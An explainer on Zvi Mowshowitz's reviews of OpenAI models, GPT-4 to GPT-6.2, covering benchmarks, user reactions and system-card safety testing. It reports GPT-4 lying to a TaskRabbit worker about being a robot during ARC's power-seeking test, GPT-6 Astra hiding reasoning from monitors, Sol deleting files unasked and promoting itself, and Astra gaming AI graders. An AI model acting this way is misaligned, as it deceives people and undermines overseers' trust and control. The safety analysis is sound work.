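# Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

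## What are these reviews, and how is each one put together?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter about artificial intelligence. It centers on a numbered weekly news roundup, which reached *AI #192* (2026) at the end of October. He also publishes long posts on single subjects, including reviews of most of the models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has released since GPT-4 in March 2023. In each review, he judges what the model can do, goes through the safety document published with it, and usually quotes many users. Some of the reviews also appear on LessWrong, a forum whose readers take a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI.

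The safety document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, safeguards and known problems. Mowshowitz also calls it a model card. System cards can be long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions), health advice, invented facts and alignment before reaching dangerous capabilities on page 71.

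Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates each model's dangerous capabilities in three areas (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and matches safeguards to the rating. The two thresholds are High and the more dangerous Critical. Mowshowitz quotes the cybersecurity definitions in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

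Three more terms come up often in these reviews. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A reasoning model works through a problem in written steps before it answers; OpenAI's first was o1. Those steps are called the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI examines them for signs of misbehaviour that the final answer might not show.

### How the format grew

Mowshowitz covered GPT-4 in that week's roundup, *AI #4*, rather than in a review of its own. The 33-section post also covered Microsoft's and Google's plans to put AI into their office software, but it already has most of the format of his later reviews. One section goes over OpenAI's announcement and the exam scores in it, and four go through the safety paper. Later sections list things people had got GPT-4 to do and things it could not do, and another covers jailbreaks.

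By 2025, Mowshowitz was devoting whole posts to single models. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or their interests, he covered the episode one week and returned to it the next in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. GPT-5 followed in August. The *‘GPT-5’ directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, includes two of his posts on it. Going by their titles, the first covers the basic facts, the benchmarks and the model card, and the second covers outside reactions. The directory also lists his posts on GPT-5.2 and on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The titles of those posts give his verdict, as does the title *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*.

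In 2026 Mowshowitz's usual pattern became a post on the system card followed by one on capabilities and reactions. He reviewed GPT-5.5's card in *GPT 5.5: The System Card* a week after release, and noted that reactions were still arriving. For GPT-5.6 he published the card post and then *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. He departs from this pattern when a card alarms him. For GPT-6 Astra, he wrote first about the model's ability to hide its reasoning from monitors, and published *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* the next day. He returned to the usual order for GPT-6.2. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz published *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) on 21 November and the reactions post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), on 27 November.

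| OpenAI model | Released | Posts by Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Sections of *AI #4* |
| GPT-4o (sycophantic update) | Spring 2025 | *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, and a post the week before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | *GPT-5s Are Alive: Basic Facts, Benchmarks and the Model Card*; *GPT-5s Are Alive: Outside Reactions, the Router and the Resurrection of GPT-4o* |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* |
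| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early 2026 | *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | *GPT 5.5: The System Card* |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview 26 June 2026, general release 9 July | *GPT-5.6: The System Card*; *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* (about 13 July) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, and a post the day before |
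| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (21 November); *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (27 November) |

### GPT-5.6: reading the card

GPT-5.6 is a good worked example because its unusual release schedule kept the two halves of the review well apart. The model comes in three sizes, Luna, Terra and Sol, which Platformer described in *OpenAI's big launch* as roughly good, better and best. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, the date on the final *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

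Mowshowitz had no access to the model during the preview, so he based his first post on OpenAI's card, before trying the model himself. The post follows the card in order, uses its headings and section numbers, and alternates between quotes from OpenAI and his replies. He gives the section on bias five words, ending in "don't care", but writes several paragraphs objecting to OpenAI's practice of judging misbehaviour by admissions in the chain of thought. In the GPT-6.2 card post, he explained that he covers what is new and important and tries to skip whatever looks exactly as one would expect, so a section he skips most likely did not surprise him.

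Mowshowitz found the GPT-5.6 card a light read compared with those of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic's cards include a good deal that OpenAI leaves out, such as a full examination of the model's alignment and possible welfare. He also complained that each company mostly runs its detailed tests on its own models, so readers cannot tell whether a score is good, and he would like the two companies to test each other's models.

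That complaint matters for the post's main verdict, that Sol is clearly above its predecessor GPT-5.5 and clearly below Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release was then restricted largely because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The evidence that Sol is above GPT-5.5 is fairly direct. Sol beat it on most of the card's capability tests, though often by modest margins, and Irregular, an outside security firm, found Sol's offensive skills level with GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. The placement below Mythos is more of an inference. When OpenAI had Sol attack widely used, hardened software, Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity. Mowshowitz guessed that Mythos would have done so at least some of the time, but he had no Mythos result on the same test. The one direct comparison he gives favored Sol, which scored 92% to Mythos's 88% on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line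 work. He set that result aside as unrepresentative of the card as a whole. He put Sol's cyber capability about a third of the way from GPT-5.5's to Mythos's, "in some abstract sense".

He acknowledged that some of this evidence was soft. For example, he thought Mythos would have rated Critical under OpenAI's definition, and reported that his readers leaned the same way. He also asked two language models for the probability, and GPT-5.5 gave about 22% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gave 20%. He thought both estimates were too low, and added that if they were right about how OpenAI classifies models, OpenAI must be trying hard to avoid the Critical label.

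### GPT-5.6: collecting the reactions

He had promised the capabilities report for several days after general release, and it appeared on about 13 July. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* gives his clearest reasoning for this kind of post. He argues that benchmarks give a general sense of the field but have never been less useful for choosing between the top models. To choose, he says, one has to use the models, talk to them and gather reports from other people who have. Those reports will contradict each other, and the reviewer has to work through the contradictions to reach an overall impression, which he calls a gestalt.

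In the Sol post, Mowshowitz still reprints OpenAI's benchmark table, but tells readers they can probably skip it. He writes that if he had to pick a single score, it would be the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Sol scored 58.9 on it, slightly behind Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but cost $1.04 per task to Fable's $2.75. Most of the post is quotation, some of it from people he names as familiar accounts on X. Many entries, including one that just says "Is good" and another that is a petrol pump emoji, read like replies to an open question about what people make of the new model.

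Mowshowitz included every reply until there were too many, then only the interesting ones, and he does not mark where the change came. The early replies are thus close to a complete record of whoever answered, while the later ones reflect his taste, which presumably favours vivid and specific replies over repeated reports that the model is fine. He sorts the quotations under headings: writing, coding and mathematics, how much reasoning effort to use, how people combine Sol with Fable. Under three headings for overall verdicts, he quotes eight enthusiasts, twelve people who found Sol good or middling but not a great leap, and three who disliked it. He introduces the last group by attributing their complaints to bad luck or personal preference, since Sol is "clearly a good model". He has reached his view by then and is willing to discount people who do not share it, so the headings do not work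 as a vote.

Mowshowitz also gives less weight to praise from before a launch. He reported the early hype on the Thursday of general release, then opened a post four days later by calling it biased, as he said such hype always is. The post does not explain why, but a likely reason is that the company chooses who tries a model early, and people who have just been given access tend to be excited. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quotes some of this praise. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, called Sol world-leading in computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary software through the screen, and said he nearly went insane when his access lapsed. Not all early testers were so enthusiastic. The investor Matt Shumer, also quoted there, wrote on X that Fable had been quite a bit better on almost every task he tried. Browne's praise for computer use held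 up well after the public release.

Mowshowitz concluded that Fable and Sol suit different work. He considered Fable more intelligent and more trustworthy as an agent, and recommended it for planning, discussing hard questions and directing other models. He recommended Sol for carrying out tasks once somebody knows what needs doing, and considered it better at web search and computer use. For the best possible answer, he advised asking both and comparing. Respondents had arrived at many versions of this split on their own. One ran Fable as the main model and had it hand jobs to copies of Sol "like they're free"; others had Sol check Fable's plans and code. Some had switched to Sol entirely, which he thought was clearly a mistake for anyone who could afford both subscriptions. He also warned readers to keep backups, because Sol sometimes deleted files nobody had asked it to delete.

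Mowshowitz ended with his own trial, giving Sol and Fable identically defined projects and asking each for editing and feedback on his writing. Fable made some good points and was almost always right. Sol returned many more notes, tried to override his style, and told him to reorganise the article. It also assigned probabilities to the post's conclusions, including only a 30% chance that abandoning Fable was clearly a mistake for someone who mainly writes code. He read that as Sol promoting itself, and said the exchange left him uneasy with the model.

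### Who answers, and what they were using

The trial is anecdotal evidence, because Mowshowitz judged a single editing job on his own writing, knew which model had written which notes, and already preferred talking to Fable. The post doesn't present it as more than that, but the trial does add to the distrust of Sol that began when he read the card.

A harder problem is that the respondents are self-selected. People who feel strongly about a new model have more reason to reply than people who barely noticed the change, and those who reply to Mowshowitz mostly follow him already. Some are partly reacting to his own opinions. David Manheim, annoyed that Sol kept stopping and needing to be prompted again, wrote that he had been misled by people who rated it as good as Fable, and he listed Mowshowitz among them. Sorting the replies into categories also makes the group look larger than it is,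 because some people appear more than once. The user Zarcolite is quoted under both coding and positive reactions, and Zander is one of the three detractors but later praises Sol's computer use. Mowshowitz doesn't give the number of people who answered, so a phrase like "the general consensus" reports his impression of the replies.

Mowshowitz compared Sol inside OpenAI's agent software with Fable inside Anthropic's. That is how people use them, but some complaints about Sol may actually be about the software around it. For its first few days, Sol also ran one level of reasoning effort above the level the user had selected. Mowshowitz mentions this as a reason to adjust some benchmark scores, but it applies just as much to the reactions, nearly all of which date from those days.

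Reviewers who did not rely on Mowshowitz's readers reached much the same view of Sol. The software developer Simon Willison, who had early access, found it very competent but not better than Fable at complex coding. Two reviewers at Every, a technology publication, used Sol for most of their work and kept Fable for the hardest tasks, and one of them also called Sol a workhorse. These reviewers are also heavy users who pay for several models, so their agreement is weak evidence of how Sol seemed to someone who has one subscription and asks only occasional questions.

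For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, Mowshowitz reported that most of the feedback was negative, even though the model scored as well as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on two indexes. Artificial Analysis scored them level when Fable ran at a setting below its maximum, and the research group Epoch AI scored them level on its own composite index. Mowshowitz explained that Astra had great intelligence but very little wisdom, because it solved extremely hard problems and then misjudged what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded something similar at launch, saying there was more to do on making the models nice to work with. The respondents had therefore probably noticed a real fault that the indexes do not measure, though feedback from volunteers cannot show how many of Astra's users would have agreed.

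## What did the reviews conclude about the models' abilities?

Mowshowitz's verdict on a model is mostly advice about when to use it, but he also tries to judge, separately, how far it advances AI. In *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis*, from August 2025, he distinguishes a model's mundane utility, the everyday benefit people get from it, from its underlying capability. When people get more use out of the same capability, he thinks the world simply gets better. More capability also brings the world closer to an AI that could transform it or take control of it. He can therefore welcome a release that is useful but not much more capable, which is roughly how he came to see GPT-5.

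### The models before 2025

GPT-4 impressed people in March 2023 partly through its exam results. In 2025, a reader who went back to Mowshowitz's coverage remarked that the main evidence of the model's intelligence had been top marks on Advanced Placement exams, which are taken in American high schools. GPT-4o followed in May 2024. OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September and the full model in December, along with o1-pro, a slower version that used more computation on each answer. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz recalled that with o1, and especially o1-pro, it had made sense to give some questions to the smaller o3-mini to save time.

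In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz complained that comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-5 ignored the gains from GPT-4o and from reasoning models. He quoted Peter Gostev, who had gone back to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. He also quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

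### o3: the gain from tools

Mowshowitz judged that o3, released in April 2025, was only modestly more intelligent than its predecessors and had improved more in its use of tools. OpenAI had trained it to decide, while reasoning, when to search the web, run Python code, analyse a file or generate an image, and to combine these on a single task. One user, Mena Fleischman, said it felt like o1 with three to ten search results' worth of relevant material added to every prompt. A careful user could have added that material by hand, but hardly anyone would have bothered each time. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought the saved effort made many more tasks worth giving to an AI.

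Mowshowitz's own use of o3 strongly influenced his assessment. He wrote that it had helped with its own review far more than any earlier model had, especially by answering questions about its system card. He also used AI more often because he no longer stopped to estimate how likely the model was to fail and waste his time.

o3's benchmark results were less consistent. It took first place on several leaderboards and scored 100% on a test of understanding long stories. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did slightly worse than o3-mini at its high setting, and o4-mini, a small model released the same day, scored almost twice as high as o3. These results didn't change Mowshowitz's recommendation, which he based on the tools.

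Mowshowitz expected to use o3 most of the time, with Google's Gemini 2.5 for very large files and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for anything it could clearly handle. He hadn't been coding lately, so for advice on code he relied on other people, who told him that o3 was excellent at designing programs and finding bugs but that a different model should write the code. A benchmark result supports them. Paul Gauthier had o3 plan changes and GPT-4.1 carry them out, and the pair set a record of 83% on the Aider polyglot coding test at a much lower cost than o3 alone. Mowshowitz's main reservation was that o3 made things up remarkably often, and where that mattered he would have Gemini or Claude check its work.

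### GPT-5: good models and a botched launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as one product containing several models, so that people wouldn't have to choose from a menu of names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. A router sent most questions to a fast model and the harder ones to a reasoning model, GPT-5-Thinking. Subscribers to the $200 plan also got GPT-5-Pro, which worked on problems for even longer.

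In *GPT-5s Are Alive: Outside Reactions*, Mowshowitz called GPT-5 a good but not great set of models. He considered GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro substantial upgrades over o3 and o3-Pro, but thought the fast model was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. He thought the most important gain was a drop in hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and guessed that this made up most of the practical improvement. He agreed with a user who described GPT-5-Thinking as o3 with far fewer hallucinations.

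GPT-5's router made the release hard to review because people often didn't know which model had answered them. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor with early access, reported that GPT-5 treated one of his problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. The same question could therefore go to one of the best models available or one of the worst. The router also broke down for part of launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber." Mowshowitz suspected many of the complaints came from people using the wrong version. Fortune covered the anger in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

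Mowshowitz told his readers to choose the model for each question themselves, although the router was meant to do this for them. The router also could not send requests to ChatGPT's agent mode or to Deep Research, its tool for long searches, so users still had to know that these existed.

OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o without warning. Thousands of people protested on Reddit, including one who wrote of losing their only friend overnight, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways, and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. Mowshowitz disliked GPT-4o, largely for its sycophancy, and wished in theory that OpenAI had not brought it back. He still thought the company should have expected the reaction, and acknowledged that GPT-4o was not meant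 for users like him.

Some protesters said they wanted GPT-4o for creative work, not for its flattery. Mowshowitz was sceptical and pointed to the emotional messages in the same discussions. Those messages show that many people were attached to the model, but not that the people who valued its writing were wrong about it. When he compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, he preferred GPT-5's eleven times and GPT-4o's nine times, and usually hated both. The close result fits his view that GPT-5 was not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o in ordinary use.

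After most of a week with the new models, he sorted his advice by how long the user could wait:

| Time available | First choice | Backup or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None: trivial questions and chat | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini Flash, according to taste | Usually better to allow more time |
| A short pause | Claude Opus 4.1 | Perhaps GPT-5-Thinking-Mini |
| A few minutes | GPT-5-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.1, then Gemini 2.5 Pro |
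| Long enough to go and do something else | GPT-5-Pro | Opus in its research mode, and Gemini's slower modes |

He left coding out of this scheme because he hadn't written any code since before Opus 4. But he rejected an OpenAI employee's claim that GPT-5 was far better than Opus 4.1 at software engineering. Epoch AI's results from that week support him. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Opus 4.1 scored 63% and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 59%.

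Experts disagreed about GPT-5. The economist Tyler Cowen called it the best learning tool he had, while Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis found it disappointing and still preferred Claude. Mowshowitz reported that his Twitter followers were split roughly evenly and that he was moving a substantial part of his work from Claude Opus to ChatGPT. He subscribed to the $200 plans of all three big companies, so price did not affect which one he used.

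### The Reverse DeepSeek Moment

The following week, Mowshowitz wrote about the conclusions people were drawing from the launch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, a reasoning model, and many people decided that China had caught up with the United States. He thought r1 was a good but ordinary model, substantially behind the best, and that people had overrated it because of a misleading story that it cost six million dollars, an attractive app that showed the chain of thought, and lucky timing.

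Mowshowitz argued that the same factors were now hurting OpenAI. People assumed GPT-5 had cost far more to build than it had. The app was frustrating in its first days, and many users judged the fast model when they should have judged GPT-5-Thinking. o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the progress since GPT-4, so the last step looked small. The name also led people to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

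Mowshowitz worried most about Washington, where he feared officials would stop preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as able as people across most intellectual work, and weaken the controls on chip exports to China. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, reported that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall and cited analysts who said that Washington no longer saw AGI as a risk and was concentrating on spreading American chips and models.

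The technical part of this argument holds up well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. This was close to the existing trend, though the margin of error was wide. Later releases also suggest that progress has not hit a wall. In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI had released to reach that level. According to a launch statement quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), the rating means that the model helps OpenAI about as much as giving every researcher a highly capable engineer as an assistant would have in 2024.

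The argument about Washington is weaker. It rests mainly on Kasten's conversations and the newspaper's analysts, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips for months before GPT-5 came out. By his account, the launch was only the latest talking point for a policy officials already had, and it is hard to say whether it misled many of them.

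Mowshowitz took GPT-5 as strong evidence against very fast progress in particular, and as weak evidence for slower progress in general. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought GPT-5 should barely change anyone's expectations.

### GPT-5.2: for the hardest tasks

Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025, soon after Google launched Gemini 3, and told staff to focus on improving OpenAI's models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) described the release as the company's most capable model series yet for professional knowledge work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, recommended it only where speed, creativity and personality hardly mattered, and the task called for plain facts or for as much intelligence, thinking or coding power as possible. He advised people to stay with Claude Opus 4.5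 for most questions that didn't involve code.

OpenAI's most striking evidence for GPT-5.2's abilities was its score on GDPval, the company's own test of office and professional tasks from 44 occupations. Judges rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a human professional's 70.9% of the time, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. Mowshowitz did not believe the model had improved that much. On Artificial Analysis's own version of the test, GPT-5.2 scored only slightly ahead of Opus 4.5. Adam Karvonen, who knew the manufacturing tasks, said an Opus model had scored close to human level on GDPval with work he thought was awful.

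On other outside tests, GPT-5.2 scored near the top without a clear lead. It tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 73 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the two also tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, with Opus 4.5 at 60. GPT-5.2 trailed both rivals by two to three points on the official SWE-bench rankings. It also did worse than GPT-5.1 on a test that subtracts points for wrong answers.

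The user reports explain why Mowshowitz limited his recommendation to hard tasks. Aldo Cortesi gave the same large job to coding agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When he returned from a three-hour walk, Gemini was stuck in a loop and Claude had not followed the specification, but OpenAI's agent had written 4,500 lines of decent code across 40 files. Another user waited seven minutes for GPT-5.2 to extract 1,000 words from a PDF. Many people also disliked its manner, calling it corporate, cold or argumentative.

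Mowshowitz found another reason for doubt in the system card. On OpenAI's own tests of dangerous capabilities, GPT-5.2 did not seem more capable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model. He suspected that OpenAI had tuned its models for a narrow range of common tasks without making them much more intelligent. He had less evidence for this verdict than he'd had for GPT-5.2's predecessors at the same stage, because people were tired of new models and said little about this one.

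### GPT-5.5: competitive again

In April 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-5.5 was the first non-Anthropic model in about four months that he considered competitive beyond narrow tasks such as web search. He began using it for tasks he could specify well and where he just wanted the right answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 when he wasn't sure what he wanted or wanted a conversation.

GPT-5.5's scores suggested a real but uneven improvement. Artificial Analysis gave it 60 on its index, against 57 each for Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, GPT-5.5 scored about ten points higher than its predecessor but nine lower than Opus. Reports on the model were mostly enthusiastic. One of the more persuasive came from SemiAnalysis, whose engineers had used Claude almost exclusively. Some of them now had Claude plan and start a project, then used GPT-5.5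 to solve problems and fix bugs.

Even people who liked GPT-5.5 complained that it took instructions too literally or skipped work they had expected. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon agreed that it was still mediocre at inferring what a user intended. When Mowshowitz polled his followers, they preferred Claude to OpenAI's models by about two to one, and as many said they had switched to Claude as to GPT. He presumed that his followers leaned towards Claude, but thought this bias was consistent enough for changes in the polls to be meaningful.

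Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) was more positive. Its reviewers found GPT-5.5 much faster than Opus 4.7, easier to work with, and better at writing than any OpenAI model since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. They also ran a new test in which a model has to rewrite a badly made program as a senior engineer would. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 on its best run and Opus 4.7 scored in the low 30s, while human senior engineers score in the high 80s and low 90s. The gap between the models is large enough to take seriously, although Every designed the test and published only the best run for GPT-5.5.

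The two reviews differ more in enthusiasm than in findings. Every found that GPT-5.5 did best on its test when carrying out a plan that Opus had written, which fits Mowshowitz's division of the work. Three of Every's five named testers made GPT-5.5 their main model for coding, writing or almost everything. Mike Taylor trusted it for routine consulting documents but kept Opus for important presentations, and Kieran Klaassen found its product designs too uneven for daily use. The reviews disagree most clearly about conversation, where Every praised GPT-5.5 but Mowshowitz still preferred Opus.

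### GPT-6.2 Astra: intelligence without wisdom

Mowshowitz saw a similar split between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when he reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In September, he called GPT-6 Astra "clearly an excellent model" in his post on its system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, but thought OpenAI risked harming the release by claiming that it was the most intelligent and most aligned model available. He was harsher about GPT-6.2 Astra in November. He had thought models no longer misread what users wanted, and he blamed the problem's return on Astra's "very low wisdom".

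Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both rated Astra level with Fable 5.2. The two models tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's index, but only when Fable ran below maximum effort. At maximum effort, ptd reported, Fable scored 64.6 at a listed cost of $26.54, while Astra scored 62.1 at $4. Mowshowitz saw no good reason to run Fable at maximum effort. Astra also did well on more specialised tests, scoring 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%.

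A model can do well on benchmarks and still annoy the people who use it, because a benchmark task normally states what is wanted and comes with a way to check the answer. People at work leave a lot unsaid and expect the model to infer, for example, which parts of a document to leave alone or when a job is finished. Getting these things wrong barely lowers a model's score on an index that averages results on well-defined tasks.

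Mowshowitz suspected that Astra's high scores and bad guesses were connected. Astra seemed to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which is not always what the user intended, and it often did more than the user asked. If he is right, some of the training that raised Astra's scores may also have made it worse to work with. This is his interpretation of the model's behavior, and he did not test it.

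SemiAnalysis reported a contrary result. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a test called GDPx, four times the previous best, mainly because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz dismissed this with a remark about how poor alignment metrics are. The result deserved a fuller answer, because a model that asks before acting is doing at least part of what he said Astra could not do.

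Mowshowitz considered Astra highly useful for anyone who could set up a task so that it needed no judgement, or who knew how to draw out the model's intelligence. Altman similarly said at launch that its abilities were extraordinary, even if using them took "a little extra work". Mowshowitz thought most people felt they already had enough artificial intelligence and would rather have some artificial wisdom. On 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that Astra was a step back in many forms of usefulness, and that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

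## How do the reviews read OpenAI's safety testing?

OpenAI publishes a system card partly to show that a model is safe enough to release, and Mowshowitz checks whether the evidence in it supports that conclusion. He asks which version of the model OpenAI tested, whether a score measures the danger in question, and what result would have crossed a threshold. He also looks for what OpenAI has left out and asks whether the safeguards match the model's risk rating.

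Showing that a model can do something dangerous is much easier than showing that it can't. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best. In its system cards for o1 and GPT-6 Astra, nearly two years apart, OpenAI warned that its results were only a lower bound on what the models could do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz replied that a company deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound.

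### GPT-4: a trial run

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, test early versions of it for power-seeking, which means trying to gain resources or influence that would help with almost any goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

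In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then gave it the CAPTCHA answer. ARC still found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

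Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had run such a test, but he thought its limits removed much of its practical value. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for the task), and he took it for granted that somebody would eventually fine-tune it to seek power. ARC also did not have the final version, which had a longer context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and was better at solving problems. He thought it was very risky to improve a model after checking it and then release it without checking it again.

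OpenAI had made the same two points in the card, where it wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. Mowshowitz therefore agreed with OpenAI about how weak the evidence was, but disagreed that it was enough to release the model. He objected to OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet capable of replicating itself, and compared it to saying that an experiment probably won't ignite the atmosphere. He wanted OpenAI to be able to say at least "almost certainly".

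Despite these criticisms, Mowshowitz valued the tests as practice, though he thought GPT-4 was too weak for them to be strictly necessary and that they were too weak to have caught a dangerous model. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, described them in much the same way. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that by the time a test shows that a model can operate independently, the right moment to stop has probably passed, because developers may already have given the model internet access during training. He wanted the limit set somewhat below a full demonstration of that ability, and Mowshowitz agreed.

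OpenAI reported that it had asked expert forecasters whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI developers. They predicted that launching more quietly and waiting another six months would both reduce this effect. Mowshowitz appreciated that OpenAI had asked, then wrote a mock dialogue in which it hears the answer and goes ahead anyway. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 could save hours of research on weapons. Mowshowitz added that people who do this research with a chatbot may avoid leaving the trail of searches and enquiries that would normally give them away, a risk the system card did not discuss.

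### o1: testing one model and releasing another

When OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, the scores in its system card were often no better than the September preview's, and sometimes worse. Dylan Patel asked publicly what OpenAI had done to the model. The OpenAI employee roon answered that the company had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during development) that was worse at following instructions. He said the released model was better than the preview in every meaningful way.

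Mowshowitz had already drafted his review by then. In it he had refused to believe the autonomy tests, which showed almost no progress, because METR had found that o1 could match people who had two hours per task. He rewrote the post around roon's explanation, sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which results applied to the released model. Two days later he had received no substantive reply.

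OpenAI had rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Its Preparedness Framework then had more levels and categories. Mowshowitz suspected that o1 deserved Medium in more areas, though High would have surprised him. He was more worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a later model Medium when it was really High.

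METR's results gave Mowshowitz a second reason to distrust low scores. METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, such as failing to use the tools provided. It had not known which tool formats OpenAI had trained the model on. Fixing even some of those failures might have raised o1's score considerably. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's own cybersecurity and autonomy tests had probably underestimated o1 similarly.

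Mowshowitz's complaint about the old checkpoint is well founded for the Preparedness tests, because roon, an OpenAI employee, confirmed it. But Mowshowitz went further than roon's statements support when he attributed the card's results on refusals and jailbreaks to that checkpoint too. He was also unsure which version some of the outside testers had used. Roon argued that these tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to show off what it can do. That defence does not help OpenAI much, because tests of a weaker model cannot certify that a stronger one is not dangerous.

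The card had no separate results for o1-pro either. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model, and later gave o3-pro no card of its own. The reason it gave for GPT-4.1 is plausible for a model weaker than one it has already tested, but outsiders have to take its word that the model is weaker. The reason is less convincing for a "pro" version, which exists because it can do more than the standard one.

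OpenAI handled this better with GPT-5 in August 2025. It labelled the fast and reasoning models separately in the system card, so readers could tell which model each result came from, although ChatGPT's router hid the distinction from users. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5-Thinking as High for biological and chemical risk. Because the system was near that threshold, OpenAI also ran its biological tests on GPT-5-Pro.

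### GPT-6 Astra: the Critical rating

By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was publishing some of its concerns before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. The model's card, published on 3 September, confirmed the rating, the first such rating for an OpenAI model.

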